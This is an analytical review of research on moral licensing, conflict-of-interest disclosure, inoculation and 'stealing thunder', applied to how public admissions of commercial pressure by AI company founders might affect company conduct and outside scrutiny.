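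Moral licensing may depend on being observed, which would explain these failures and matter a good deal for public figures. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which other people could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated the effect at 0.51 for observed participants and −0.01 for unobserved ones. On this account, people allow themselves a small lapse because they have built up a reputation that can withstand it, and online replications miss the effect because nobody is watching. But the two groups of experiments differed in other ways, and Rotella and colleagues could not classify 35 of the studies. A large new experiment that varied observation directly would provide much stronger evidence.

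*Moral Accounting and Real Effort* (Feess, Sarel and Schilling, 2026) describes the evidence on such balancing of good and bad acts as still mixed. The effect seems close to zero for people who act in private. It may be moderate for people who know that others will judge them, though that estimate is much less certain. The finding that disclosure worsens advice does not depend on this debate, because strategic exaggeration alone could produce it.

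### Evidence from companies

Two studies of companies point towards licensing, although neither involves candour. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for a short online job and told some of them that the firm supported a charity. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Telling workers about the charity raised the number who cheated or shirked by at least a fifth. List and Momeni ran further versions of the experiment to look for the reason and concluded that it was moral licensing.

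Unusually, the employer did the good deed here, and the workers treated it as licence to misbehave. If candour works like charity, a founder's admission could affect staff who never made it, such as an engineer who feels that a company so open about its failings has earned some slack. However, the workers were strangers doing a brief task, and their misconduct hurt the firm. Employees at an AI lab have careers there, and the lapses that concern outsiders would often benefit the company, at least for a while.

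In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong followed 49 Fortune 500 firms and found that those with better records of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly towards groups such as employees and customers. The relationship was stronger in firms whose chief executives made a public show of being moral. That finding is closer to the situation of an outspoken founder than any laboratory result is. But 49 firms is a small sample, and the researchers could not randomly assign firms to be responsible. A company that expects trouble may take up good works in advance, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody felt that good deeds entitled them to behave worse.

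### When disclosure reduces bias

Advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse the conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one. They could be paid for a high guess from the client, or only for an accurate guess. 63% of advisers accepted the conflict when clients would not learn about it, compared with 33% when clients would. With disclosure, average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and clients earned more than twice as much. Most advisers who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason.

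A further experiment with 248 university alumni tested voluntary disclosure. Of the advisers who could not disclose, 39% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% of those who had to disclose and 23% of those who could choose. Voluntary disclosure therefore worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure. However, clients in the experiment found out when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, whereas the public seldom learns what a company has decided not to mention.

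Advisers who accepted the conflict and had to disclose it did not give significantly worse advice than those who accepted it in secret. Sah and Loewenstein suggested that people feel less licensed by a disclosure when they chose the conflict themselves. The comparison involved only 48 advisers, so it is weak evidence that licensing disappears here. The evidence is stronger for the main finding that disclosure can help before anyone gives advice, by making a conflict embarrassing to accept.

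Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have something to lose. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found less bias when clients received feedback on earlier advice and advisers could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found a similar result when clients could punish bad advice. Sunita Sah argued that disclosure can remind professionals of their duty to put clients first, particularly in medicine, where that norm is strong.

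Cain and Banker objected that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the narrow range in which the true value lay, so a client who later saw advice outside that range could be sure the adviser had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a client who asked for sanctions against a bad adviser always got them. Some of Sah's medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient. Real conflicts more often involve uncertain answers and advisers who sincerely believe advice that suits their interests. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is fair and applies strongly to AI. A team that judges a new model safe enough to release is usually interpreting incomplete tests. If the judgement turns out badly, outsiders will struggle to tell bias from an honest mistake.

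Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested whether competition for clients would solve the problem when advisers can still plausibly deny any bias. Clients chose between two jars of coins they could not see. Each client used star ratings from earlier clients to pick one of two advisers, then relied on that adviser's estimates. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client and another 50 cents if the client chose Jar A. One extra star made an adviser about 32 percentage points more likely to win the client.

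Without disclosure, advisers did not favour Jar A. With disclosure, they valued the same jar 52 cents higher when it was Jar A than when it was Jar B. Competition seems to have kept advisers honest until disclosure gave them an excuse for bias. The bias was small, about 3% of a jar's value, and the evidence for it is weaker when the analysis accounts for each adviser having made many estimates. A reputation that clients can act on probably limits the harm from disclosure, though it may not reverse the perverse effect.

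### From advisers to AI companies

Olah's disclosure differed from those in these experiments, where an adviser tells one client about one payment just before giving one piece of advice. He spoke publicly about pressures on a whole industry, and nobody had to act on his advice right away. But he presented the pressures as something the labs cannot escape, so they resemble the unavoidable conflicts that made disclosure backfire more than the ones advisers could refuse.

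However, some conflicts inside an AI company are avoidable. The company can decide whether to tie bonuses to revenue for the people who approve releases, or whether to pay its outside model testers in shares. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that a company required to publish such arrangements might drop some of them. A general statement about commercial pressure gives the company no reason to drop them, because it doesn't disclose any particular arrangement.

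Strategic exaggeration would require whoever made the admission to make a later claim to an audience that remembers it. A company that has spoken openly about commercial pressure might expect a regulator to distrust its safety results, and so describe them with more confidence than its own testers have. The coin-jar researchers could measure exaggeration because they had the advisers' private estimates. To do the same, a regulator would need something like the testers' written assessments from before anyone drafted the public summary.

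Licensing, by contrast, would mean that people in the company approved something they would otherwise have refused, because the company's candour made it feel acceptable. A release committee might cut two weeks from a safety test and reassure itself that the public already knows what pressure the company is under. Managers might turn down a request for outside review on the grounds that the company has always welcomed criticism. These decisions would count as licensing only if the admission made a difference to them, since a company that would have cut the test anyway is giving in to pressure.

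General admissions may make licensing more likely because they require little sacrifice from the speaker. Donnelly and colleagues cited earlier research in which good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that required one led people to go on behaving well. If that holds, a speaker who names a damaging lapse would be less likely to behave badly afterwards than one who earns applause for a general admission. But Donnelly and colleagues also stressed that nobody understands well when licensing occurs and when consistency does, so this is only a plausible guess.

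Suppose a company loosens a safety pledge, or otherwise behaves worse, after one of its founders makes an admission. The admission may not be the cause. Growing competition might have prompted both the founder's words and the company's later conduct. The company might also have planned the change beforehand, and that plan might have led the founder to make the admission. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (2012) reported that people who expected to do something that could look racist first tried to establish their good character. An insider who sees an unpopular decision coming has a similar reason to be candid early.

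Conduct can also appear to get worse when it has not. Suppose a company commits ten lapses in the year before an admission and ten in the year after. If journalists uncover two in the first year and four in the second because the admission encouraged more of them to investigate, reported lapses will double. A drop in reported lapses would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that journalists were investigating less.

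Researchers could learn more by comparing a company that made an admission with similar companies that faced the same competition but made none. They would need a measure that doesn't depend on press attention, such as the number of days each company spent testing its models before release. The comparison would still be rough because there are so few frontier labs. A company willing to study itself could run a better test by giving its reviewers realistic but fictional release decisions, having half the reviewers read their founder's admission first, and checking whether that half approves more of the risky releases.

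## What a disclosed conflict does to the people who hear it

Disclosure is supposed to protect listeners by letting them correct for the speaker's bias, which takes more than suspicion. Suppose a company reports that its AI model gives dangerous answers to 2% of test questions, and that companies in its position typically report half the true figure. A listener who learns about the company's conflict of interest might trust it less but still plan around 2%, when the right correction would be to plan around 4%. Even a listener who plans around 4% might buy the product anyway, or vote against regulating the company, for unrelated reasons. Researchers who measured trust, belief and behaviour separately have found that disclosure can change one without changing the others, or move them in opposite directions.

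### Less trust, more compliance

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain described six experiments on how disclosing a conflict of interest can make people trust an adviser less and yet be more likely to do what the adviser wants. For the first experiment, they recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two sets of small prizes, A or B, and rolled a die for a prize from that set. The best prize was a $20 Amazon voucher in set A and a $5 voucher in set B, and 98% of people in a pilot survey preferred A. Most advisers had a conflict of interest, because they got their own die roll only if the chooser picked B.

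The adviser filled in a form that listed all the prizes and recommended one set. Some of the advisers with a conflict also had to write out a statement explaining it, which ended "so it is in my interest that you choose die B". The others were told not to mention it. The adviser then handed the form to the chooser, a stranger, and watched them circle A or B. Choosers could see the prizes themselves, so they hardly needed the advice.

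When advisers kept the conflict secret, 42% of choosers picked B, compared with 76% when advisers disclosed it. Even among choosers whose adviser recommended B, disclosure raised the share who picked it from 53% to 81%, so worse advice does not explain the difference. With disclosure, these choosers agreed less that the adviser had put their interests first (2.86 on a five-point scale, versus 3.35 without it). They were also less pleased with their choice and more uncomfortable about turning the recommendation down.

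Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the discomfort of refusing someone who is begging. The adviser states a fact about who gains, but the chooser hears a request for a favour, and both know the chooser has heard it. The chooser feels no such pressure when the adviser's stake is secret.

The later experiments varied the prizes, the source of the disclosure, the chooser's privacy and the adviser's expertise. The table shows how many choosers picked the worse set of prizes when their adviser had a conflict.

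| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser discloses | Third party discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original version | 42% | 76% | – |
| 2. Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | – |
| 3. Different sources | – | 75% | 53% |
| 4. Adviser aware or unaware of the disclosure | – | 77% | 60% if aware, 43% if unaware |
| 5. Choice made after the adviser had left | 12% | 42% | – |
| 5. Choice made in front of the adviser, then reconsidered in private | 21% | 71% at first, 41% in the end | – |
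| 6. Adviser knows more than the chooser | 55% | 82% | – |

The third and fourth experiments help explain the result. Choosers who read about the conflict in a note from the researchers trusted the adviser about as little as those who heard it from the adviser, but they complied less often. Knowing about the conflict seems to lower trust, and hearing about it from the adviser seems to create the pressure to comply. Generosity alone would not explain the difference, because both groups knew that a stranger would benefit.

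Privacy weakened the effect but did not remove it. In the fifth experiment, choosers who decided after the adviser had left were still 30 percentage points more likely to pick B if they knew about the conflict. Time to reconsider helped more. Among choosers whose adviser disclosed the conflict and recommended B, 88% chose B while the adviser was watching. Once the adviser had gone, 50% still chose it, compared with 28% in the group without disclosure. That gap was not statistically significant, but the comparison involved only 49 choosers, so the gap could easily be real. Even the private choice was not completely private, because the adviser later received a $5 voucher by email if the chooser had picked B.

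The stakes were low throughout, and some choosers may not have minded giving up a slightly better chance of a voucher. Choosers also described their feelings after choosing, so those who had picked the worse prizes may have mentioned pressure partly to excuse themselves. The differences in their choices are therefore better evidence of social pressure than their survey answers.

### Worrying about seeming to accuse someone

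A listener may also follow advice to avoid seeming to distrust the adviser, which Cain and Banker list as part of the burden of disclosure. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain named this worry insinuation anxiety and examined it in four later experiments. If a doctor has just mentioned earning a fee from a treatment, a patient who turns it down can seem to be accusing the doctor of corruption, whatever the patient's actual reason.

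In three of the experiments, participants imagined being a patient while they listened to a recording of a doctor. In the first, which had 112 participants, the doctor recommended a clinical trial. When he added that he would receive a referral fee, trust fell from 4.02 to 3.68 on a five-point scale. Participants also worried more that if they refused, he would think they considered him biased (3.13, compared with 2.41). Their stated likelihood of taking the advice hardly changed, possibly because the two reactions cancelled out.

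The second experiment, with 785 participants, compared ways of disclosing a doctor's financial interest. Trust fell by similar amounts whether the doctor simply mentioned the interest, mentioned it because the law required it, or had the receptionist hand out a written disclosure. The legal requirement made no detectable difference to people's anxiety, but the written disclosure raised it less than hearing about the interest from the doctor did.

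In the third experiment, the doctor needed more patients in a trial to publish the results. The 485 participants, all alumni of one university, trusted a doctor who badly needed them about as little as one who could easily find other patients. They most trusted a doctor who said he had nothing to gain. Listeners should trust a doctor less when the conflict is larger, so these participants may have noticed that a conflict existed without considering how large it was. However, this is a weak test, because a separate group had rated the two conflicts as only slightly different in size.

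In the second and third experiments, participants said a disclosed conflict would make them less likely to follow the advice, the opposite of what people did in Pittsburgh. The fourth experiment therefore used real money. An interviewer on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island offered 253 passengers $5 to complete a survey, then let them exchange the cash for a lottery worth $4.72 on average. He earned 50 cents for every passenger who took the lottery.

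Without any advice, 8% of passengers took the lottery. When the adviser recommended it, 20% did, and when he also disclosed his bonus, 42% did. The extra conversation does not explain the increase, because only 17% took the lottery when he warned of some risk instead of mentioning the bonus. Passengers who heard about the bonus still trusted him less than those who received the same recommendation without hearing about it.

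The increase came almost entirely from women. Disclosure raised the share of women who took the lottery from 15% to 47%, while the share of men went from 32% to 29%. The researchers had not predicted this difference. One middle-aged man gave all the advice, so nobody knows whether a different interviewer would have had the same effect. The overall rise in insinuation anxiety fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment shows that disclosure can increase compliance in a real encounter, but it is much less clear why.

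The difference between the recordings and the ferry is a reason to be cautious about surveys. People who imagine a conversation may underestimate how awkward it is to refuse someone in person. If people told a pollster that an AI executive's admission would make them more sceptical, that would be weak evidence of how they would behave in a meeting with the executive.

### When disclosure raises trust

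Disclosure can increase trust. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reported a field study and five experiments with online blogs. Readers trusted a blogger more when the post included a short, clear disclosure of a conflict of interest, and they also thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor. They seem to have taken the disclosure as a sign of expertise, perhaps because companies usually pay people who know something about the subject. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about what the disclosure meant.

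*Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes* reports the opposite result from an experiment on online recommendations, in which sponsorship disclosures generally lowered people's trust in a product reviewer. The results could differ because some readers paid more attention to the disclosure than others. Neither result reliably predicts how people would respond to a company's founder.

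A speaker might also hope to earn trust by seeming honest. In the first Pittsburgh experiment, advisers who had disclosed their conflict thought their advice was more honest than conflicted advisers who had not disclosed thought theirs was. But the choosers rated the two groups as about equally honest, even though nobody had told them that the disclosure was compulsory.

Some audiences may take little notice of a conflict. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports three experiments in which people read about a scientific claim and then about someone who disputed it. The researchers varied whether the critic had relevant expertise and whether they had a vested interest. Students gave some weight to the vested interest when deciding whether to believe the claim, but an online group and a general Australian group largely ignored it. All three groups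 responded to the critic's expertise. Each experiment had only 105 to 110 participants, so the researchers could have missed modest effects.

AI insiders have both expertise and a vested interest. Someone who sees a headline about Olah's speech may mainly learn that a co-founder of Anthropic understands the industry's dangers, which is a reason to believe what he says next. A legislator's adviser who reads the whole speech has more time to ask how the incentives Olah described might affect Anthropic's claims about its own models. If the blog experiments are a good guide, the admission is more likely to raise the headline reader's trust than the adviser's.

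### Do experts discount correctly?

Trained readers might handle conflicts better, and medical researchers have tested this in two very different ways. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of trials of made-up drugs, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. Each physician read three summaries, of trials that varied in quality. One summary gave no source of funding, one named the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), and one named a large drug company.

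In an NEJM study by Kesselheim and colleagues, physicians were less willing to believe and act on industry-funded trials, whatever their quality, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School. The researchers were concerned because they thought credibility should depend mainly on a trial's methods. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on the journal's website, took the physicians' side.

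The right discount depends on how much sponsors influence the results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on planning trials, cites a review of 75 studies of research methods that found industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research. If bias explained the whole difference, about a quarter of industry's favourable conclusions would be due to the sponsor. The true share could be smaller, because companies may choose to test drugs that already look promising.

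Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and an independent trial reaches a favourable conclusion 90% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After a favourable trial, a reader should be 90% confident that the drug works. Suppose also that industry trials reach favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, and that the whole increase comes from drugs that don't work. Those drugs would get a favourable conclusion 44% of the time, and the reader should be only 67% confident. But if a strict trial design limited the sponsor's influence, so that ineffective drugs got a favourable conclusion only 15% of the time, the reader should be 86% confident.

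Readers should therefore discount a rigorous trial less than a weak one, but usually still a little. A sponsor can influence which results get published even when the trial was sound, and earlier research found that industry trials favour the sponsor even after accounting for their quality. Nobody can say whether Kesselheim's physicians discounted too much, because the drugs were hypothetical and had no true effect to compare with their judgements. Their response seems rather blunt, though, if they discounted good and bad trials equally.

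*Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the second test, a randomised trial in the regular peer review of a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, from 2014 to 2018. For each paper, some reviewers received the authors' conflict of interest declarations and others did not. The 838 reviewers rated 1,480 papers from 1 to 5 on suitability for publication.

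The declarations had no detectable effect. When authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew about it rated the papers 2.96 on average, and those who didn't know rated them 2.85. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so any drop in ratings was probably too small to matter. The journal's editors had previously said it would take a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision on a paper.

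Some of the declarations, such as those listing government and university grants, gave reviewers little reason to be suspicious. Only 115 of the papers reported commercial funding. For those papers, the average rating was 2.88 with the declaration and 2.85 without it. This smaller comparison is less precise, but it still makes a drop of 0.4 unlikely. Magnus Løberg, a researcher at the University of Oslo, suggested to the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet that conflicts may affect a paper's credibility more than its perceived quality. The reviewers were rating quality, so they might have doubted a paper's conclusions without lowering their scores.

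In a follow-up survey, the reviewers said conflicts were important and strongly believed they could correct for them. Yet when the researchers asked what scores they would have given in the other group, their answers were almost the same as the scores they had already given. John and colleagues pointed out that nobody tells reviewers what to do about a conflict. Reviewers could recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask for another expert, and there is no agreement about which is right.

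The physicians may have reacted more strongly because they knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding. John and colleagues argued that people in such studies know they are supposed to distrust industry, and that seeing several summaries in a row draws attention to the funding. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that this information greatly affected their confidence in a trial's conclusions. The physicians also had only a summary, while the peer reviewers could examine the full paper, so the funding source was relatively more informative to the physicians.

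Overall, experts seem to give conflicts too little weight in their normal work, and perhaps to discount findings indiscriminately when a study asks them to think about funding. An AI regulator could avoid relying on either reaction by deciding in advance how to respond to a conflict. For example, it could have an independent team repeat any safety test that a company ran on its own model and used to justify a release.

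A claim may also continue to influence listeners who know about the speaker's conflict. Cain and Banker cite research showing that advice affects people's estimates even when they know the advice is random. They also argue that people wrongly think of conflicts as a problem of corrupt individuals. A listener who thinks this way and decides that Olah is honest may see no reason to discount Anthropic's claims.

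### How to test an AI company's admission

None of the experiments above tested an admission by an AI executive. The doctors and advisers in them disclosed that they would gain but, unlike Olah, never said that the gain might affect their judgement. Someone who doubts Anthropic's advice because of the company's incentives is repeating what its co-founder said, so the doubt is less likely to seem like an insult. An admission of influence might therefore cause less insinuation anxiety than an ordinary disclosure, and asking for criticism might reduce it further.

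A direct experiment could give everyone the same safety report from a fictional AI company, together with its recommendation to release a new model without an outside inspection. The researchers could base the report on real test results and make it understate the failure rate by a known amount. They could then assign participants at random to five groups:

- one reads nothing about the company's incentives;
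- one reads a statement from an executive about commercial pressure;
- one reads the same statement with an acknowledgement that the pressure affects the company's decisions;
- one reads about the pressure in a news report;
- one reads an equally long and candid statement from the executive about something else.

Participants would say how much they trust the executive and estimate the model's true failure rate. The estimate would show whether they had discounted the report by the right amount. To measure behaviour, the researchers could give each participant some money to keep or to put towards a real independent test of an AI model. Some participants would decide in private, and others on a video call with someone playing the executive. The researchers would also ask whether the law should require outside inspections, and could repeat the question two weeks later to see whether any effect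 lasted.

With about 390 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for compulsory inspections from 50% to 60%. If the admission raised trust but made people less willing to pay for a test, it would weaken outside scrutiny. More accurate estimates of the failure rate would mean that disclosure was working as intended. Researchers should also recruit legislative staff and journalists, since members of the public rarely decide whether anyone inspects an AI company.

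### People who depend on the company

The social pressure in these experiments came mostly from dealing with the adviser in person. Most people who hear about an AI executive's admission never meet the executive, so they have nobody to disappoint or offend. Legislators do meet executives at hearings and in private, but they usually vote later, and they have staff, opponents and constituents who expect them to ask hard questions. A journalist who writes a critical article is doing what readers expect. So the findings on compliance probably apply only weakly to these groups.

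These findings apply better to people who need something from the company. A reporter may want another interview, and an academic may rely on the company for research funding or early access to models. An outside tester may hope for another contract, and a safety researcher at a charity may want to work at the company. Sah and colleagues expected the pressure to be stronger in continuing relationships than between strangers who meet once. Unlike the choosers in Pittsburgh, these people also have a selfish reason to avoid offending the company.

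Suppose an executive tells a tester that the company is under pressure to release a model this month, then asks whether the latest results are serious enough to justify a delay. The tester may trust the company less, but now also knows that a delay would hurt it and that the executive will see a critical answer as a choice to cause that harm. Even if the executive meant the remark as a warning to be careful, the tester can still take it as a request for an answer that won't delay the release.

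Sah and colleagues recommended that advisees hear about a conflict from someone other than the adviser, make their decision away from the adviser, and have an impersonal way to refuse. The tester could learn about the release schedule from a written document, decide after the meeting, and send the conclusion to a third party. This would reduce the social pressure, but a tester who needs the company's next contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Sah and colleagues thought policymakers should concentrate less on disclosing conflicts and more on reducing them.

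## Admitting a fault before critics raise it

An admission can also affect how people react to later criticism of the company by others. If a founder has already said that money could sway the company's decisions, readers may care less when a journalist reports six months later that it did. Researchers have studied two ways this could happen. Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of a criticism and a rebuttal, so that the full criticism later persuades them less. Stealing thunder means revealing damaging facts about oneself before an opponent does, which concedes the facts instead of disputing them.

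### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He thought people avoid hearing arguments against their beliefs, so they hold some beliefs confidently but have never practised defending them. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to viruses.

To inoculate people against attacks on a belief they hold, a speaker first warns them that others attack it. This mild threat gives them a reason to defend the belief. The speaker then states a weakened version of the attack and answers it in detail. When people meet the full attack later, they can reuse that answer and may think of other answers.

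In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire described an experiment with 168 University of Illinois students, who thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They read passages about health beliefs that students there rarely doubted, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Some passages gave reasons for a belief, while others refuted two arguments against it. In the same two-hour session, students also read 600-word attacks on some of the beliefs. These attacks used either the arguments they had just seen refuted or two new ones.

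Students then marked their agreement on a scale from 1 to 15. Average agreement was 12.44 for beliefs that nobody had attacked or defended, and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. The table shows the averages when students read a defence before the attack.

| Defence | Attack used the same arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the belief | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation of two counterarguments | 12.16 | 9.96 |
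| Reasons, then refutation | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutation, then reasons | 11.35 | 11.19 |

A refutation on its own gave almost complete protection against the arguments it covered and none against new ones. It also didn't make students agree more strongly before the attack. An opinion poll taken straight after an inoculating message could therefore show no change, even if the message had made later criticism much less persuasive.

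Protection against new arguments may take time to develop. McGuire noted that two earlier experiments had found considerable protection when the attack came two days or a week after the defence. He suggested that people need time to think of further defences for a belief they have never had to defend, and that their motivation to do so eventually fades.

### Inoculating the public against criticism of a company

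An AI company's admission can follow the same pattern. "We face bad incentives" is a weakened criticism because it mentions a pressure but no decision that went wrong. "So do all our rivals, and we know it" is the answer to that criticism. Suppose a newspaper later reports that Anthropic cut short a safety test to beat a competitor. A reader who remembers Olah's speech might think that every lab does this and that Anthropic at least admits it. The reader may then lose interest in the shortened test, even though it is no less risky.

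This protection may have limits. McGuire's refutations failed against new arguments when students had nothing else to rely on, and a newspaper report on a particular test is a new argument. He also warned that his findings might not apply to controversial beliefs. Many people doubt that AI companies will put safety before money, so they have no confident belief for an admission to protect.

In 2004, Wan and Pfau tested inoculation as preparation for a corporate crisis. According to Einwiller and Johar's *Countering accusations with inoculation* (2013), it worked on people who already liked the company but not on those who were neutral or hostile.

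Einwiller and Johar's own experiment had nearly the opposite result. Consumer advocates had accused an electronics retailer of advertising bargains without stocking enough of them. Some members of a consumer panel saw an advertisement explaining how the retailer researched demand to keep its shops well stocked. Others saw the same advertisement with an opening remark acknowledging the criticism, and a third group saw neither. Ten days later, everyone read an article containing the accusation.

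The final sample had 136 people. Among those who identified least with the retailer, people who had seen the acknowledgement believed the accusation less, thought better of the retailer and were less inclined to share the accusation. Those who identified most with the retailer kept their good opinion of it whether or not they had seen the acknowledgement. The researchers had made up the advertisements, so the protection did not depend on the retailer's explanation being true. The effect on sharing matters for accountability because a regulator or legislator may never hear about a criticism that doesn't spread.

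Einwiller and Johar consider inoculation suitable only against false accusations, since it involves a rebuttal. But AI companies do face conflicting incentives, so an insider who admits this is mostly stealing thunder rather than inoculating.

### Stealing thunder in mock trials

A lawyer whose opponent knows something damaging can raise it first or wait. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) compared these choices in two simulated trials. In one, 257 students read or heard about an assault case. Either nobody mentioned a damaging piece of evidence about the defendant, the prosecutor raised it, or the defence lawyer raised it before the prosecutor repeated it. In the other, 148 students heard a civil negligence case in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's main witness. Either nobody mentioned it, the other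 side's lawyer revealed it, or the witness did.

The students then gave verdicts as jurors would. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less damage when the side it hurt had revealed it first. A statistical analysis of the students' answers suggested that revealing it made that side seem more credible, and that this affected the verdicts. Williams and colleagues still wanted more research on why the tactic works.

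Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found another reason in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*. Mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging when the side it hurt had revealed it, even if the lawyer did nothing to play it down. The tactic worked whether or not the opposing lawyer also mentioned the evidence, but it stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used it on them. In other mock-jury research, stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only when jurors could not think the case through carefully.

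These two explanations would have different consequences for an AI company. If an admission makes the speaker more credible, the public may believe the company's next safety report too readily. If people instead reinterpret the fault, they may come to see "commercial pressure" as a normal part of business rather than a reason to check the company's work.

Critics could copy the opposing lawyer and point out that companies benefit from admitting a fault first. Some commentators already treat Anthropic's warnings about its models as marketing, so part of the audience has heard a similar argument. But this doesn't help people distinguish a calculated admission from a sincere one. A sincere company would lose the benefit too, and might be less willing to admit a fault next time.

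### Companies that break their own bad news

Companies can benefit in the same way as the lawyers. In *Softening the blow*, Fennis and Stroebe described three experiments in which consumers learned bad news about a company either from the company or from a third party. The same news did less harm to consumers' trust in the company and their willingness to choose it when the company disclosed the news itself. The benefit appeared only for companies that started with a poor reputation, which suggests that Anthropic, with its relatively good reputation for safety, might gain little.

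Revealing a crisis first may also save a company from having to discuss responsibility. *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* reports that a company could simply give the facts if it revealed a crisis itself, but needed to add a response, such as accepting or rejecting responsibility, if someone else revealed it. Accountability in Bovens's sense, however, requires the company to explain and justify what it did.

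Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016), in *Is old news no news?*, found that when an organisation had disclosed its own crisis, people paid less attention to later bad publicity, and the attention they did pay did less harm to the organisation's reputation. In a further study, this was true however involved people were in the crisis, whereas when the organisation had not disclosed it, people's attention depended on how involved they were. Self-disclosure might therefore reduce scrutiny even from people with a strong reason to care.

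Reporters might also lose interest, since they cannot get an exclusive on something a company has already announced. But they might find the story easier to write once the company has confirmed the basic facts. These experiments measured how audiences reacted, not which stories reporters chose to cover.

Companies don't always benefit from admitting a fault first. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that the benefit disappeared when people knew the company was trying to persuade them, much as it had for the jurors. People attached to the brand took the bad news better than others did. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six paired cases of real crises in Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that the tactic may work differently, or less powerfully, in different places.

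### Admitting a fault without answering it

It also matters whether the speaker answers the criticism. Researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions points against the speaker's position as well as points for it. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of two-sided messages, which covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants. On topics other than advertising, messages that raised an opposing point and refuted it were seen as more credible than one-sided messages and were more persuasive. Messages that left the point unanswered were seen as no more credible than one-sided messages and were less persuasive.

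Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that advertisements admitting a weakness tended to be more credible. That finding may not apply to AI insiders, because advertisers usually admit a weakness that matters less to buyers, and a conflict between profit and safety is not a minor flaw.

Olah left the criticism largely unanswered, because he didn't claim that Anthropic had overcome its incentives. O'Keefe's results suggest that people would be less willing to trust the company than if he had not mentioned the incentives. Amodei's podcast remark was closer to a refutation, since he said that Anthropic did more safety work than other companies despite the pressure.

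O'Keefe compared admitting a weakness with not mentioning it. The mock trials, where lawyers gained from revealing evidence without playing it down, compared admitting a weakness with letting an opponent reveal it. The results don't necessarily conflict, so whether an admission helps depends on how likely the fault is to come out anyway.

Suppose an admission lowers public trust in a company by 4 points, and exposure by a critic after the company has kept quiet lowers it by 10. The company then loses less trust on average by admitting the fault if the chance of exposure is above 40%. People who follow AI already discuss the companies' commercial incentives, so the chance of exposure is close to 100% and a company would lose less trust by admitting them. But a shortened safety test that only six employees know about might have a 10% chance of coming out, and the company would lose less trust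 on average by hiding it.

A company that reasons this way will admit what outsiders already know and conceal the rest. The general admissions of 2026 fit that pattern, but a sincere founder could make the same admissions if they had no lapse to report or couldn't discuss one for legal reasons.

### When an admission helps the critics

Lawyers disagree strongly about whether to volunteer bad news, because a lawyer who misjudges weakens the client's case for nothing. An AI company takes a similar risk. Before Olah's speech, someone who said that money could influence Anthropic's safety decisions might have sounded cynical. The same person can now quote a co-founder and move on to asking which decisions money has influenced. A legislator can read the quotation to an executive at a hearing, and the executive cannot easily dismiss the question as hostile. The criticism is also more respectable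 to people who would have ignored it from an activist.

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues more broadly that naming a fear about oneself backfires. Gioino thinks that by repeatedly associating Anthropic with safety, Amodei implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe, including Anthropic. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because any of these might make people think of a crash. During a wave of hijacking and bombing threats in the 1980s, Pan Am nevertheless ran a campaign insisting that it was safe. In December 1988 a bomb brought down Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people.

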